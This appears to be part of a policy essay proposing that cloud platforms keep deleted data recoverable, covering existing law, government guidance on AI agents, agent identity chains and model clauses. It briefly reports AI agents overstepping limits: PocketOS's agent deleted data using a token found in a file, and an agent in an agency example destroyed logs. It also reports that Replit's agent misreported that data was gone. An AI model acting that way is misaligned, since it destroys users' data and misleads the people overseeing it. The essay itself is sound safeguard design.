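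The US rule has the broadest wording. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* requires organizations to keep "retrievable exact copies" of electronic health data and have procedures to "restore any loss of data". An agent's mistaken deletion is clearly a loss, but the rule doesn't specify a backup frequency or retention period. Testing is "addressable", meaning an organization must do it if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the organization must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure if there is a reasonable one. Another addressable provision calls for an exact copy, when needed, before moving equipment. A new rule could extend this precaution to risky deletions by requiring a snapshot first.

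The AI Act's override rule has limited relevance to deletions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output and can stop it. This duty falls on the maker of the AI system, not on the platform that stores the data. A recruiter may be able to reverse an AI system's rejection of an applicant, but that doesn't restore the applicant's file if the system has deleted it. A stop button would have done little for PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds. An ordinary coding agent also probably isn't high-risk, in which case the rule wouldn't cover it.

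The override rule will also take effect later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties for one large group of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk systems will not have to comply until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

A small software firm like PocketOS may fall outside all four laws. In Europe, the GDPR would still require it to be able to restore personal data, but the firm would have to arrange this itself.

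### What governments advise about agents

On May 1, 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate), advises organizations to prioritize resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. It recommends that agents get human approval before resetting a system or deleting critical records, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

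The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it, and running agents where they can't write to logs.

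Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated the same month, also calls for human approval of irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. It recommends limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt, and refusing an action by default if the approver can't be reached. It also suggests checking how often approvers reject requests and how quickly they answer, because fast answers and few rejections may mean that approvers aren't reading the requests.

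IMDA's example is *permanent* deletion, so a deletion that the platform can undo for 30 days would presumably not need the same approval. To follow this advice, a company has to know which of its agent's deletions are permanent, and it depends on the platform for that information. IMDA advises companies to check the security features of outside products and, if those features are lacking, to choose another product or give the agent a narrower job.

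Both documents are voluntary. They are mainly for organizations that build or use agents, and neither recommends that database hosts or file stores offer a recovery period.

### Should the rule apply only to agents?

A rule limited to agents would not apply to ordinary scripts, including those that delete millions of temporary files a day. It would also be easier to defend politically, because agents are the new development. But platforms often can't tell whether a request comes from an agent.

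A person may ask one agent to plan a job, and that agent may pass part of it to another, which uses a tool to send the request. Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorization systems typically identify only the most recent caller in such a chain. IMDA notes that systems built to identify one individual also have difficulty when an agent works for several people or creates further agents.

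Both sets of government guidance recommend giving each agent its own identity, which it proves cryptographically. Tallam would have platforms check the whole chain and allow only what every member of it may do:

permissions for the request = owner's permissions ∩ planning agent's ∩ acting agent's

A shop's owner might be allowed to delete anything permanently, while the planning agent may make only reversible deletions and the acting agent may delete only test databases. When the owner's request passes through both agents, the acting agent can then delete only a test database, and only reversibly. Tallam's software made such decisions in a few microseconds, but the full system has not yet been tested with live agents.

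Even a good identity system works only for agents that use it, and PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in a file. Stricter rules for identified agents would also give impatient users a reason to let their agents use a personal token instead.

The recovery period should apply to every caller because people make the same mistakes as agents. A rule covering only agents would not have applied to GitLab's engineer or Atlassian's script, though customers lost access to their data in both cases. Agent identities would still be useful for setting extra limits, such as barring identified agents from permanent deletion, and for counting how often agents delete the wrong thing.

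### A model requirement

The clauses below could go into a law, a contract or a technical standard with small changes.

#### Platforms and actions

> A company that stores data for customers must keep databases, storage volumes, files, encryption keys, projects and accounts recoverable after deletion. Replacing a file, wiping a volume and setting data to expire all count as deletion, as does removal by the company's own software. Deleting a project or account does not shorten the protection of anything inside it, including backups. A database host must also offer point-in-time recovery for at least seven days.

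The broad definition closes gaps that have already led to data loss, such as Railway's treatment of wiped volumes and Google's accidental deletion of UniSuper's systems. Platforms would only have to offer point-in-time recovery because of its running cost.

Small providers can fairly object that they would have to build all this with far fewer customers to pay for it. A new requirement could give them a longer deadline and let them rely on the recovery period of the cloud company they rent from, as long as their own customers can use it. A provider like Instaclustr would then not have to pay for two recovery periods on the same data.

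Files on people's own computers would need a separate duty on the makers of agents or operating systems.

#### Every interface

> The same protection applies to deletions through the website, the API, command-line tools and any other route, including older versions of each. It also applies regardless of how the customer created the data.

Making deletions reversible in an existing API can break programs that depend on it. A script that deletes a volume and immediately creates another with the same name will fail if the old one still occupies the name or counts toward a limit. Platforms should therefore free the name and the customer's quota at once, keep the deleted copy under a separate ID, and restore it alongside any newer volume with the same name.

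If deleted data no longer counts toward the quota, the platform may need a separate, much higher limit for it. Otherwise, a faulty agent could fill the host's disks by repeatedly creating and deleting volumes.

#### Minimum period and price

> The recovery period is at least 30 days for databases, volumes, keys, projects and accounts, and at least seven days for single files. Nobody may read or use deleted data until someone restores it. The platform may not charge more for deleted data than for live data.

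Any fixed period will be too long for some customers and too short for others. These two are based on the earlier estimates of storage costs and of how late people notice a loss, but both rest on little data. Lawmakers should let a regulator set the periods and revise them once platforms report how long customers take to ask for a restore.

The price limit prevents a platform from using a legal duty as an excuse to charge a high fee. The platform can still raise its prices for everyone, so some customers will pay for protection they don't want.

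#### Permanent deletion

> Before the period ends, only a person may delete the data permanently, using a credential that no agent or script holds. The same rule applies to shortening the period or turning it off, and either change affects only later deletions.

A confirmation page on the platform's website may not be enough. IMDA points out that an agent that controls a computer and browser can do anything a person can do with them. The approval should therefore come from a separate device, such as a phone or a hardware security key.

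This will annoy companies that automate their cleanup, but most of them don't need immediate permanent deletion. They can make ordinary deletions and let the recovery period run out. One approver is enough, so a one-person business can comply. The clause won't stop an intruder who has taken over both the owner's account and phone, so platforms should also offer immutable backups.

#### Exceptions

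> A person with the separate credential may permanently delete data immediately to meet a verified legal duty, or if its exposure could cause harm that revoking a key or password would not prevent. A customer may mark data as temporary when creating it. The recovery period does not apply to temporary data for its first seven days.

Every exception gives an agent or an attacker another way to destroy data. The exceptions for legal erasure and exposed data limit this risk by requiring a credential that agents don't hold. The exception for exposed data doesn't cover passwords and keys, because revoking them works better than deleting them.

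Temporary data is harder to handle because the agent that creates a database may also mark it as temporary. Staff may then start using the database for real orders and forget the label. Customers can therefore set the label only when they create the database, and it expires after a week.

Suppose an agent creates a test database on March 1. If the agent deletes it on March 3, the platform can destroy the data immediately. If the shop has started taking orders through the database and an agent deletes it on March 20, the 30-day period applies. The label would also suit the shop's 1 TB store of resized photos. The shop's software replaces every file within a day, so the label never expires and the shop avoids paying for 7 TB of old copies.

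#### Notice to a person

> When someone or something deletes a database, volume, key, project or account, the platform must immediately tell a person the customer has named. The message must identify the data and the credential used, and give the steps and deadline for restoring the data. The platform must send a reminder at least two working days before that deadline.

People ignore messages that arrive too often, and some agents create and delete thousands of database branches. The platform could send no messages about deletions of temporary data and list single-file deletions in a daily summary. A shop that deletes one real database a year would then get two messages about it.

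The message also has to reach a person. If an agent reads the shop's email, the agent may archive the warning before the owner sees it, so at least one copy should go through a channel the agent can't access, such as a text message to the owner's phone. Naming a second contact would help when the owner is away.

#### Restore tests

> At least once a year, the platform must test the restore process that customers use, including access settings, and must practice restoring many customers at once. It must publish how many restores succeeded and how long they took.

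Cloud providers under NIS2 already have to test restores and document the results. This clause would also require platforms to test the customer's own restore process and the kind of mass restore that Atlassian hadn't prepared for, and to publish the results. Platforms can use test accounts of realistic size to avoid exposing customers' data.

A few successful tests prove little. If each restore fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* restores in a row all succeed is:

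(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of restores fail, ten test restores in a row will still all succeed about 60% of the time. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a platform needs about 300 test restores without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Large hosts can automate that many, but small hosts may need several years of results to reach that number, so the rule should require small hosts to publish the number of tests as well as the success rate.

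#### A statement that software can read

> The platform must state in a standard format whether each action in its API can be undone, who can undo it and for how long. Its response to a deletion must give the exact deadline for a restore, the ID needed to perform it and anything it will leave out.

An agent's software could use the platform's statement to follow the government guidance automatically. It would ask a person first if the statement gives no recovery deadline, and let the agent continue if the deadline is 30 days away. The statement would also make an agent less likely to tell its user wrongly that the data is gone, as Replit's agent did.

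The statements could be wrong, as the comparison of developers' hints with the researchers' labels suggested. The deadline in the response should therefore bind the platform, which would be in breach if it couldn't restore the data before then. Attackers could also search the statements for actions that nobody can undo, but they can usually learn this from public documentation, so the added risk seems small.

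### Law, contracts, standards, liability or defaults

The same clauses would work quite differently depending on who adopted them.

| Instrument | Likely speed | Reach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Years | Every platform it covers | Regulators and courts |
| Procurement | Months, as contracts come up for renewal | Platforms that want the buyer's business | The buyer, through audits and the right to leave |
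| Technical standard | Often years | Platforms that adopt it | Weak, unless a law, contract or auditor requires it |
| Liability | Years for each case | Platforms whose customers can afford to sue | Courts, after the loss |
| Voluntary default | Days to months | One vendor's customers | None |

Railway changed its API within days of the PocketOS accident. By contrast, the US government proposed an overhaul of its health-data security rule on January 6, 2025, and now projects final action in July 2027, 30 months later, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that the dates aren't fixed.

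The EU may be able to require a recovery period without a new directive. Article 21(5) of NIS2 already lets the Commission set technical requirements for cloud providers, so the Commission could try to add the period to the 2024 regulation. Article 21 is meant partly to limit the effect of incidents on a provider's customers, which supports using it this way. But providers could argue that a deletion made with a valid token is not a security incident. Lawmakers could settle this in NIS2 itself, which was under revision in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

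Procurement is probably the fastest way to get an enforceable duty. DORA requires financial companies and their suppliers to consider standard contract clauses written by public authorities. If a financial supervisor published a recovery clause, banks could adopt it as they renewed their contracts. A host that built a recovery period for banks might extend it to everyone, since one deletion process is easier to maintain than two. It might instead sell the feature only to large customers, which would leave out firms like PocketOS.

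DORA could also give a technical standard some force, because financial companies may use only suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards. It also covers suppliers outside the EU. Once supervisors designate one as critical, financial companies may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months.

Liability works poorly on its own. PocketOS's loss involved its own stored token, Cursor's safeguards and Railway's API, so a court would have had to divide the blame among three companies while rental customers were still waiting for their cars. Liability could still support the other instruments. For example, a platform that promised to restore data by a deadline and failed could owe compensation. Lawmakers might also protect platforms that meet all the clauses from claims over mistakes by their customers' agents. This protection would encourage adoption without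 a mandate, but it should not cover a platform that offers only tokens with far more permissions than customers need.

Some clauses suit one instrument better than another. A vendor can, on its own, lengthen its recovery period or apply the same deletion rules to its API and its website. The machine-readable statement needs a common standard, because an agent that works with 20 services can't depend on 20 private formats. Restore tests need an outside auditor or regulator, since few vendors will volunteer to publish their failures.
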